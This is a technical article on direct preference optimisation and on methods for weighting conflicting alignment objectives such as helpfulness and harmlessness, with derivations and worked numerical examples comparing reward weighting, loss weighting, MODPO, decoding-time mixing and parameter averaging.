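# Direct preference alignment without a reward model, and control over trade-offs between objectives

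## Preference pairs, reward models and objective weights

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers train a large language model to give answers that people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. The training data are comparisons in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The older method uses these comparisons to build a separate scoring model, then trains the language model to score well. Since 2023, many developers have skipped the scoring model and fitted the language model directly to the comparisons. These approaches are called direct methods, and the best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

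Both recipes began with a single notion of "better", but developers usually have several. They want an assistant that is both helpful and harmless, and these goals conflict on some prompts. A developer can give each objective a numerical weight for how much it should count. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model follows those weights, and about whether a separate scoring model helps or hurts.

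### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_w$ (the winner) and $y_l$ (the loser). One widely used collection, from the AI company Anthropic, holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two replies and a label showing which one a person preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Most people, for example, can pick the better of two summaries faster than they can write a good one.

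A single comparison gives an order and no amount. To recover an amount, almost all of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

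The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

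### Training in two stages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older recipe. In its first stage, developers fit an explicit reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. They adjust it until the recorded preferences become as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

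over the data. In the second stage the language model, written $\pi$, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually one called PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the language model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty helps because the reward model learned from answers much like the reference model's, and its scores become unreliable on other kinds of text. Without the penalty, the language model could also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

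*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) identifies two approximations in this recipe. The first is that a score for each single answer can replace judgements about pairs. The second is that a reward model fitted to collected answers will also give sensible scores to new answers from the language model. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first, because it still relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

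### How DPO does without the reward model

The derivation starts from the second-stage objective, for any reward function at all. For a single prompt, maximising reward minus penalty is the same as minimising the average, over the model's own answers, of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The products no longer sum to 1 over all answers, so one divides them by their total, $Z(x)$. The expression then becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a particular probability distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. The model has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best model for reward $r$ is therefore

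$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

The formula scales the reference model's probability for each answer up or down according to the answer's reward, then renormalises. It was known before DPO but is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could write.

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

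$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human preference through the language model's own probabilities. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the optimal one, and maximising the likelihood of the data, gives the DPO loss:

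$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss from the first stage of RLHF, with the implicit reward $s_\theta(x,y)$ in place of the explicit reward. The margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers. DPO has a reward model in the sense that one can always compute a score from the language model, but it has no separate one that a developer could inspect, correct or reweight before training the language model.

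In an invented example, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −46 to the better of two equally long answers and −40 to the worse, so it is about 400 times as likely to generate the worse one. After some training, the log-probabilities are −44 and −43, a rise of 2 for the better answer and a fall of 3 for the worse. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin is 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, which is the model's implied probability that a person would choose the better answer. The loss on this pair is −log 0.62, or 0.47. Before training it was 0.69, because both implicit rewards were zero and the implied probability was one half.

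The worse answer is still about 2.7 times as likely as the better one. A positive margin means that training has made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one than it was in the starting model, but the model may still produce the worse answer more often. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that, after DPO, the better answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

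Each pair pushes the model to widen the margin, and the push weakens as the margin grows. On the pair above, the factor that scales the push has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can improve while the winner's probability falls, provided that the loser's falls further. When annotators disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite margin. If four in five prefer one answer, that margin is log 4, about 1.39, because that is the reward difference at which Bradley-Terry predicts an 80% vote. How far the model must move to reach the best margin depends on both the vote share and $\beta$. In this example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the two answers' log-probabilities must shift by almost 14 relative to each other.

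DPO worked well on single objectives from the start. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters on film-review sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

### Other direct methods

Four later methods keep the basic plan but change the loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO's inventors worried that DPO regularises too weakly, because if annotators always choose the same answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as this gap grows without limit. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues,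 2024) bases Kahneman-Tversky optimisation on a psychological theory of gains and losses. Each training example is a single answer marked desirable or undesirable, and the loss compares its implicit reward with a shared baseline. SimPO also removes the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to lead by a set amount. *ORPO* (2024) presents odds ratio preference optimisation, which also needs no reference model and adds a term to the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss that raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

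All of these methods drop the explicit reward model from the training loss, but some experiments still use one to build the training data. In some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train, ranked them with an existing reward model, and used the top answer as the winner and the bottom one as the loser. A stronger reward model gave significantly better results. If reward models distort what people want, the labels carry that distortion into training even when the loss doesn't include a reward model.

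### Several objectives and their weights

In BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, each pair of answers has two labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions. An answer that supplies them ranks higher on helpfulness, in the narrow sense, while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Because the two labels rank the answers in opposite orders, this is called a conflicting pair. Conflict can be common, even on topics that aren't dangerous. When the same researchers compared 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries on overall quality and brevity, the better summary was not the briefer one in 60% of pairs.

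A developer states the desired balance as a list of objective weights, one per objective, each between 0 and 1 and together summing to 1. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness leaves 0.2 for harmlessness. Most methods feed the weights into some kind of weighted sum, whether of reward scores, of losses or of the parameters of separately trained models. For the reward version the target is easy to write down. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, define it as the model that maximises

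$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

which is the RLHF objective with the weighted total in place of the single reward. Some researchers prefer to have no weights at all: *MINT* (2026) selects training pairs by whichever objective is doing worst, a rule that aims at balance and gives the user nothing to set.

Models that trade one objective for another are usually compared by Pareto dominance, which doesn't require weighting the objectives. A model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Suppose model A scores 9 out of 10 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, model B scores 6 and 7, and model C scores 5 and 6. B dominates C, so nobody who cares about these two objectives has a reason to choose C over B. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the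 choice between them depends on what the user values. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front.

Researchers usually trace a front by training at several weights and plotting the results. This is resource-intensive because each weight needs its own training run and its own copy of the model, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes, so published fronts often rest on a handful of points. A front also shows only the trade-offs that a method reached, not how behaviour depends on the weights. A method can have an excellent front even if its model at equal weights behaves almost exactly like its model with a weight of 0.8 on one objective. Steerability is how far, and how regularly, behaviour changes as the weight changes. Weight fidelity is how close the trained model comes to the trade-off that the stated weight specifies.

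### What losing control can mean

Researchers who say that a method loses control of a trade-off may mean any of three different failures, and a fix for one may not help with another.

The method may be unable to express the trade-off that the developer wants, which is a well-known weakness of weighted sums. Suppose three candidate models score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two objectives. None dominates another, and a developer who needs tolerable performance on both would choose the third. But if the weights sum to 1, the third model always totals 4 and one of the other two always totals at least 5, so no weighting selects the third. Switching at random between the two lopsided models would give an average of 5 and 5, but if one objective is safety, few people would accept an assistant that is dangerous on half of all requests. A related problem is that the derivation of DPO assumes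 a model that can give any probability to any answer. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) stress in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that real networks have far too few parameters for that. Some rewards therefore correspond to no model that training could produce.

In other cases the target is well defined and achievable, but training misses it. The sentiment experiment of Rafailov and colleagues shows this with a single objective. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each model earned at a given distance from the reference model. Across 22 training runs covering the different methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance, even when PPO had direct access to the true reward. Both methods pursue the same objective in theory, so the gap came from the optimisation, not the specification. Better tuning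 or longer training might have closed it, but neither would help with a trade-off that the method cannot express.

The most awkward failure is that the result can depend on which answers annotators are asked to compare, even when their preferences stay the same. Gopalan and colleagues construct a small example with three possible answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable parameter, which can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. Training starts from equal probabilities, which give an average reward of 2, and the preference data are unlimited and free of error. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises the probability of the first and so lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three. With $\beta$ at 1, the average reward drops to about 1.85. If nearly all the comparisons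 are instead between the first answer and the second, it rises to about 2.20. A developer who sets objective weights on top of such a method therefore has only partial control over the trade-off, because the composition of the dataset also affects it.

### The claim from 2026

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that naive pooling of preferences makes training unstable and produces poor trade-offs, and that methods with explicit reward models end up "distorting user-specified preferences". If both claims hold, a developer who wants control over a trade-off should drop the reward model and take more care over how the objectives combine. The paper's experiments provide much more evidence about pooling than about distortion, because they compare the researchers' own method, which adjusts the training step when objectives conflict, with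 two alternatives, neither of which uses an explicit reward model.

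## Derivations: what a weight means in each method

The meaning of a weight depends on where it enters the calculation, and we need to know that meaning before we can tell whether a method distorts a stated weight. A developer can multiply reward scores by the weight, multiply training losses by it, or use it to blend finished models. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies direct methods along these lines. Some short algebra shows that this choice can decide which of two answers the trained model favours.

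In a hypothetical example, one prompt has two answers. Answer A is more detailed than answer B but riskier. Its helpfulness reward is higher by 1, and its harmlessness reward is lower by 5. Under Bradley-Terry, 73.1% of people judging helpfulness choose A, but only 0.7% of people judging harmlessness do. The developer puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. Let $z$ be A's implicit reward minus B's, or the margin of A over B. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are $e^{10z}$, so it favours A when $z$ is positive. The calculations on this pair come from no cited paper.

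### Reward weighting as an exchange rate

In reward weighting, as the objective in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) makes explicit, the weights multiply average rewards, so they act as prices. At 0.8 to 0.2, one unit of helpfulness is worth four units of harmlessness. Choosing B over A gives up one unit of helpfulness and gains five of harmlessness, which is more than the four needed to justify the trade. With the usual KL penalty, the best model's margin equals the difference in weighted reward:

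$$z = 0.8 \times (+1) + 0.2 \times (-5) = -0.2$$

B wins and becomes about 7.4 times as likely as A. A wins only if the developer raises the helpfulness weight above 5/6 (about 0.83).

The weights set an exchange rate between objectives, measured in Bradley-Terry units, where a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the higher-scored response. Rescaling one objective's rewards changes that rate. If someone divided the harmlessness scores by 5 to give both objectives a similar spread, the same weights would produce a margin of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and A would win. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier work some researchers subtract the lowest reward, while others subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Only the second method changes what a stated weight means, because it includes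 division.

Reward weighting also takes strength of preference into account, but its units measure strength by how consistently people judge one answer less harmful, not by how severe the harm is. A harmlessness difference of −5 means that 993 people in 1,000 would call B the less harmful answer. A slightly rude answer next to a polite one could get the same −5 as instructions for making a poison next to a refusal, because in both cases nearly everyone agrees on the order.

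### Loss weighting as a share of the vote

Loss weighting, which papers abbreviate as DPO LW, computes an ordinary DPO loss for each objective and minimises the weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LW}} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{helpful}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmless}}$$

Suppose first that many people label the pair for each objective, so that the labels occur in Bradley-Terry proportions. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the shares choosing A on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Each label for A contributes $-\log\sigma(z)$ to the loss and each label for B contributes $-\log\sigma(-z)$. Collecting terms, the loss on this pair is

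$$-q \log \sigma(z) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-z), \qquad q = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2$$

This is the loss for a single group of annotators in which a share $q$ chose A. It is lowest when $\sigma(z) = q$. Here $q$ = 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 0.586, which gives a margin of about +0.35 and makes A more than 30 times as likely as B.

With the same preferences and weights, reward weighting favors B here and loss weighting favors A, because reward weighting averages the reward differences and loss weighting averages the vote shares. Once nearly everyone agrees that A is more harmful, making it even more harmful can barely change the vote. If the harmlessness difference were −50 instead of −5, the margin would fall from −0.2 to −9.2 under reward weighting, but only from 0.348 to 0.343 under loss weighting. The helpfulness votes alone give A 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.585 of the weighted vote, which is more than half,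 so no degree of harm could tip the result to B.

Datasets such as BeaverTails record one label per objective instead of a vote share. The helpfulness label then names A, the harmlessness label names B, and the loss is

$$-w \log\sigma(z) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-z)$$

The minimum is at $\sigma(z) = w$, or $z = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$. At $w = 0.8$, $z = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, and A becomes roughly a million times as likely as B. The minimum does not depend on the rewards, so any conflicting pair with these two labels has the same best margin, whether the stakes on either side are large or trivial.

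The best margin for A over B varies with the helpfulness weight as follows:

| Weight on helpfulness | Reward weighting | Loss weighting, many labels | Loss weighting, one label per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.00 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.40 | −0.24 | +0.41 |
| 0.7 | −0.80 | +0.06 | +0.85 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | +0.35 | +1.39 |
| 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.66 | +2.20 |
| 1.0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | no upper limit |

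A starts to win at a weight of 0.83 under reward weighting, at 0.68 under loss weighting with many labels, and at 0.50 with one label per objective. A developer who tunes a weight under one method and reuses it under another is therefore specifying a different trade-off.

### Where loss weights have no effect

With fixed labels, the weight matters only on conflicting pairs. If both labels name A, the two losses are identical and their weights add up to 1, so the combined loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$ for every weight, and its minimum lies at an infinite margin. Li and colleagues count conflicts, where the weight could move the best margin, in 54% of the pairs in BeaverTails, but in only 12% of those in HelpSteer, another public dataset, when they use three of its objectives.

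Sometimes the objectives don't share prompts. A developer might collect helpfulness comparisons on everyday questions and harmlessness comparisons on dangerous requests, so that each pair enters only one of the two losses. Multiplying that loss by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum, so if a model could treat every prompt separately, changing the weight from 0.8 to 0.3 would have no effect. Real models share parameters across prompts, so the weight does affect them, but the algebra doesn't determine how much.

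On a conflicting pair, the two losses pull the margin in opposite directions. As the margin grows, the pull towards A weakens and the pull towards B strengthens, and with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness they balance at log 4. The margin is therefore limited on pairs where annotators disagree but free to grow where they agree. Li and colleagues write that the two losses are negatives of each other. If they were, the weighted sum would be 0.6 times the helpfulness loss, and training would push the margin towards infinity even on conflicting pairs.

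The same formula appears in research on labelling errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes a "conservative" version of DPO for datasets in which a known share of the labels is wrong. It adds the loss on the recorded label to the loss on the reversed label, weighting each by the chance that the label is correct. With an error rate of 20%, this is identical to loss weighting on the pair above. A developer who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.2 therefore treats the pair just like a developer who cares only about helpfulness and expects one label in five to be wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues prefer a corrected loss that subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it. Given four labels for A and one for B, their correction would again push the model towards A without limit. That is sensible if the fifth label was an error, but it would remove the influence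 of a minority objective.

A third answer, C, that is as harmless as B but less helpful by 1 creates a further difficulty. With many labels, the best margins are 0.35 for A over B and 0.78 for B over C. Margins must add up, so A should lead C by 1.12, but the votes on that pair imply a lead of only 0.88. No model can match all three margins, and the compromise depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. Under reward weighting, the margins are −0.2 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C, which add up.

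Chen and colleagues' guarantee that their method respects the user's weights also concerns vote shares. They prove that any point where their algorithm settles is a critical point of the weighted DPO loss, where the gradient is zero. For a pair with opposite fixed labels, and a model free to set the margin, that point is again $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. On the example pair, their method misses the user's preference if the weights are meant as an exchange rate, and reward weighting misses it if they are meant as vote shares. Their claim that reward models distort stated preferences therefore can't be settled without knowing which meaning the user intended.

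### Weighted IPO

The squared-error loss of IPO makes the effect of the weight easier to see. Let $h$ be the change in the log-odds of A against B since the reference model, and let $\tau$ be IPO's penalty strength, the counterpart of $\beta$. A label for A pulls $h$ towards $1/(2\tau)$ and a label for B pulls it towards $-1/(2\tau)$. With opposite fixed labels the weighted loss is

$$w\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + (1-w)\Big(h + \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

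Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$h = \frac{2w-1}{2\tau}$$

which is linear in the weight. With $\tau$ at 0.1, each increase of 0.1 in the weight raises $h$ by exactly 1. At a weight of 0.8, $h$ is 3 and A becomes about 20 times as likely as B, compared with a million times under DPO. At a weight of 1, $h$ stops at 5. On pairs where the labels agree, the best value is $1/(2\tau)$ for every weight, so here too the weight affects only conflicts.

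These targets are relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave it in the wrong order, if the reference model favoured the worse answer strongly enough. A weight below 1 makes this more likely because it shrinks the target. At a weight of 0.8, if the reference model is more than 20 times as likely to give B as A, the trained model would still favour B.

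IPO is also easier to interpret when there are many answers. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* derives it by maximising the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn competitor, minus the KL penalty. A weighted sum of squared errors is smallest at the weighted average of the targets. If all objectives draw their comparisons from the same answers, weighted IPO therefore maximises the weighted average of these winning probabilities, minus the KL penalty. Loss weighting is then the same as reward weighting, with the winning probability as the reward, and the inconsistency among three answers disappears. However, the weights are still vote shares, and an extreme harm counts for no more than a unanimous vote.

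A developer who wants protection from extreme harm might prefer to set a minimum standard instead of a weight. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to problems with such constraints.

### MODPO: reward weighting without reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues designed multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) to reach the optimum of reward weighting with a loss much like DPO's. The derivation begins with the best model for the weighted reward. On any pair, its margin is

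$$z = w_1\,\Delta r_1 + w_2\,\Delta r_2$$

where $\Delta r_1$ and $\Delta r_2$ are the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness reward. The prompt-dependent constant cancels, as it does in DPO. Solving for the helpfulness difference gives

$$\Delta r_1 = \frac{1}{w_1}\big(z - w_2\,\Delta r_2\big)$$

Bradley-Terry links $\Delta r_1$ to the helpfulness labels. Substituting the right-hand side into the usual likelihood, with the model in training in place of the best one and an estimated harmlessness reward $\hat r_2$ in place of the true one, yields the MODPO loss:

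$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_1}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - w_2\big[\hat r_2(x,y_w) - \hat r_2(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\right)\right]$$

The average is over only the helpfulness data, $\mathcal{D}_1$. Harmlessness enters through the subtracted term, which Zhou and colleagues call a margin, although it differs from the margin between implicit rewards. With more than two objectives, this term is a weighted sum over all of them except the one that provides the labels.

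The optimum is the same as for reward weighting. A log-loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the expression inside the sigmoid must equal $\Delta r_1$ on every pair. Rearranging gives back $z = w_1\Delta r_1 + w_2\Delta r_2$. These margins determine the implicit rewards up to a constant for each prompt, and the requirement that the model's probabilities sum to 1 fixes that constant. Only one model fits, and it is the best model for the weighted reward. Zhou and colleagues also prove that subtracting the extra term doesn't restrict the rewards the model can represent.

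On the example pair, the subtracted term is 0.2 × (−5) = −1, so the expression inside the sigmoid is $(z+1)/0.8$. Setting it equal to the true helpfulness difference of 1 gives $z$ = −0.2, as before. Training moves $z$ to this value even though 73% of the labels favour A. At the start, $z$ is zero, so the expression is 1.25 and the implied share of helpfulness votes for A is 78%. This is higher than the actual 73%, so training reduces $z$.

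Without the division by the weight, helpfulness would count at full weight instead of 0.8, and the best margin would be 1 − 1 = 0 instead of −0.2. The division also makes the loss undefined when the labelled objective has zero weight. Otherwise, the choice of labels is free in theory. Training on harmlessness labels with a helpfulness reward model gives $(z-0.8)/0.2 = -5$, so $z$ is again −0.2. Zhou and colleagues tried several such designs on synthetic safety data and found similar performance.

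MODPO avoids reinforcement learning but still needs a reward model for every objective except one. Zhou and colleagues used the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained language model as harmlessness scores in the safety experiments, and reused public reward models in the question-answering experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore list MODPO as not reward-free. MODPO does use less computation, taking 4.0 GPU-hours to train one safety model, compared with 13.8 for reward weighting with reinforcement learning. But errors in the reward model still affect it. If the harmlessness model estimated the difference as −3 instead of −5, both methods would arrive at +0.2 and favour A.

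### Mixing the models' output probabilities

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, leave training alone and apply the weights while the model writes. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), needs one trained model per objective. It follows from the formula for the best model, since the weights sum to 1 and the reference probability can be split between the objectives:

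$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2)/\beta} = \big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_1/\beta}\big)^{w_1}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_2/\beta}\big)^{w_2} \;\propto\; \pi_1^{w_1}\,\pi_2^{w_2}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the best models for each objective alone. Raising each model's probabilities to its weight and multiplying the results reproduces reward weighting without further training. In the example, the helpfulness model has log-odds of +10 for A against B and the harmlessness model has −50. The weighted sum is 8 − 10 = −2, which is a margin of −0.2.

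The result requires both models to share a reference model and a value of $\beta$. Wang and colleagues attach the same condition to the equivalence of RLHF and DPO solutions. If the values of $\beta$ differ, $\beta$ acts as a hidden weight. If the developer had trained the harmlessness model at 0.2 instead of 0.1, its log-odds would be −25, the weighted sum would be 8 − 5 = +3, and A would win with the stated weights unchanged. Shi and colleagues also derive different mixing rules for penalties other than the usual KL divergence, so the same weights would blend the same rewards differently under those penalties.

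The formula also applies to complete answers, whereas MOD mixes probabilities one token at a time. Both models may give a token high probability even though no continuation after it is likely under both. The exact formula lowers that token's probability accordingly, but a token-by-token rule can't, because it doesn't take later tokens into account. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation may hurt performance.

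The weights are exponents, so they can be negative or greater than 1. Weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness made Shi and colleagues' models far more harmful, lowering the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. Anyone who can run the separate models can therefore reverse an objective as easily as promote it.

### Averaging the models' parameters

MOD has to run every model at once. A cheaper option is to average their parameters into a single model:

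$$\theta_w = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2$$

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for models trained by reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues adapted it to DPO under the name DPO soups.

Averaging parameters has no general connection to averaging rewards, so Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses, which they tested in experiments. The first is that an averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the separate models' scores. The second is that the averaged models together cover the Pareto front. If they do, a lemma establishes that some average is optimal for any stated reward weights, without showing which one. They suggest either using the reward weights as the averaging weights or tuning the averaging weights on separate data.

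The two sets of weights can differ even when the theory works well. Imagine a model with one parameter, a helpfulness reward of $-(\theta-\theta_1)^2$ and a harmlessness reward of $-5(\theta-\theta_2)^2$. Quadratic rewards of this kind belong to the simplified setting in which Rame and colleagues prove that their hypotheses approximately hold. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted reward is highest at

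$$\theta = \frac{0.8\,\theta_1 + 0.2\times 5\,\theta_2}{0.8 + 0.2\times 5} \approx 0.44\,\theta_1 + 0.56\,\theta_2$$

A developer who wants the 0.8 trade-off must use an averaging weight of 0.44. A weight of 0.8 would produce a model too close to the helpfulness specialist, because the harmlessness reward falls more steeply.

The stated weights are correct in the special case where the models differ only in a final linear layer. Shi and colleagues show that averaging parameters is then equivalent to MOD, so the example again gives −0.2, apart from the error of working token by token. This equivalence isn't guaranteed when deeper layers differ. For example, an attention layer multiplies two parameter matrices together, so reversing the sign of both leaves its behaviour unchanged. Averaging the original and reversed layers at 0.8 and 0.2 shrinks each matrix to 0.6 of its size and their product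 to 0.36, so two models that behave identically would average to one that behaves differently. Models that start from the same parameters and move only a little are unlikely to diverge like this, and Rame and colleagues limit their argument to such models. Shi and colleagues prove that there are networks and rewards for which no average is optimal, but their proof doesn't establish how common these are.

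### Assumptions behind the algebra

These calculations find the minimum of a loss, assuming unlimited comparisons that cover every answer, a model that can represent any probability distribution, and training that reaches the minimum.

The assumption about data is fragile because strength of preference is visible only in how often people choose each answer. If the dataset has one helpfulness label favouring A and one harmlessness label favouring B, these labels can't distinguish a harmlessness difference of −5 from one of −0.1. MODPO's subtracted term would still slow the model's move towards A, but the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, and the model would eventually favour A. Blending the outputs of two DPO models with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a similar problem. If their training stopped at margins of $+m$ and $-m$, the blend would have a margin of 0.8$m$ − 0.2$m$ = 0.6$m$, which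 also favours A. With so little information, methods that should implement an exchange rate between the objectives instead add up weighted labels, regardless of how large the underlying differences are.

*A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the unlimited push as a contradiction within DPO, because the best model has a finite margin. The contradiction arises only with fixed labels. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves more generally that DPO and RLHF can have different optima. If an implicit condition of the standard derivation fails, a model with a slightly wider margin than the RLHF optimum has a lower DPO loss.

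In practice, a model can infer how strong a preference is from similar pairs, provided that it can't memorise each label. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* suggests that explicit reward models benefit from fitting their data imperfectly, which keeps their scores finite, and that DPO loses this protection. On real data, the exchange rate therefore depends on limits to how closely the model can fit the data, but the proofs assume no such limits.

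MOD can also lose reward when its component models are not quite optimal. Shi and colleagues bound this loss by $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in any answer's log-probability and $C$ limits how far the models have moved from the reference. If $C$ is 3 and $L$ is only 0.1, the bound is about 4, which is 20 times the margin between A and B in the example.

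## Theorems on what is lost with and without a reward model

Real models can't represent every reward and every distribution of answers, and theorists have asked whether this limitation hurts DPO or RLHF more. Their theorems cover only a single true reward, with no trade-offs between objectives, but any weighted version of either method has the same weaknesses.

### Four combinations of adequate and limited models

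Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so any gap must come from what the models can represent. They score a trained model by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, the quantity both methods are designed to maximise. A reward model is adequate if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward, and a language model is adequate if some setting of its parameters reproduces the best distribution of answers for that reward.

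| | Adequate reward model | Limited reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate language model** | Both methods optimal | DPO optimal, RLHF equal or worse |
| **Limited language model** | RLHF as good as the model allows, DPO equal or worse | Either can win; equal if both models have the same limits |

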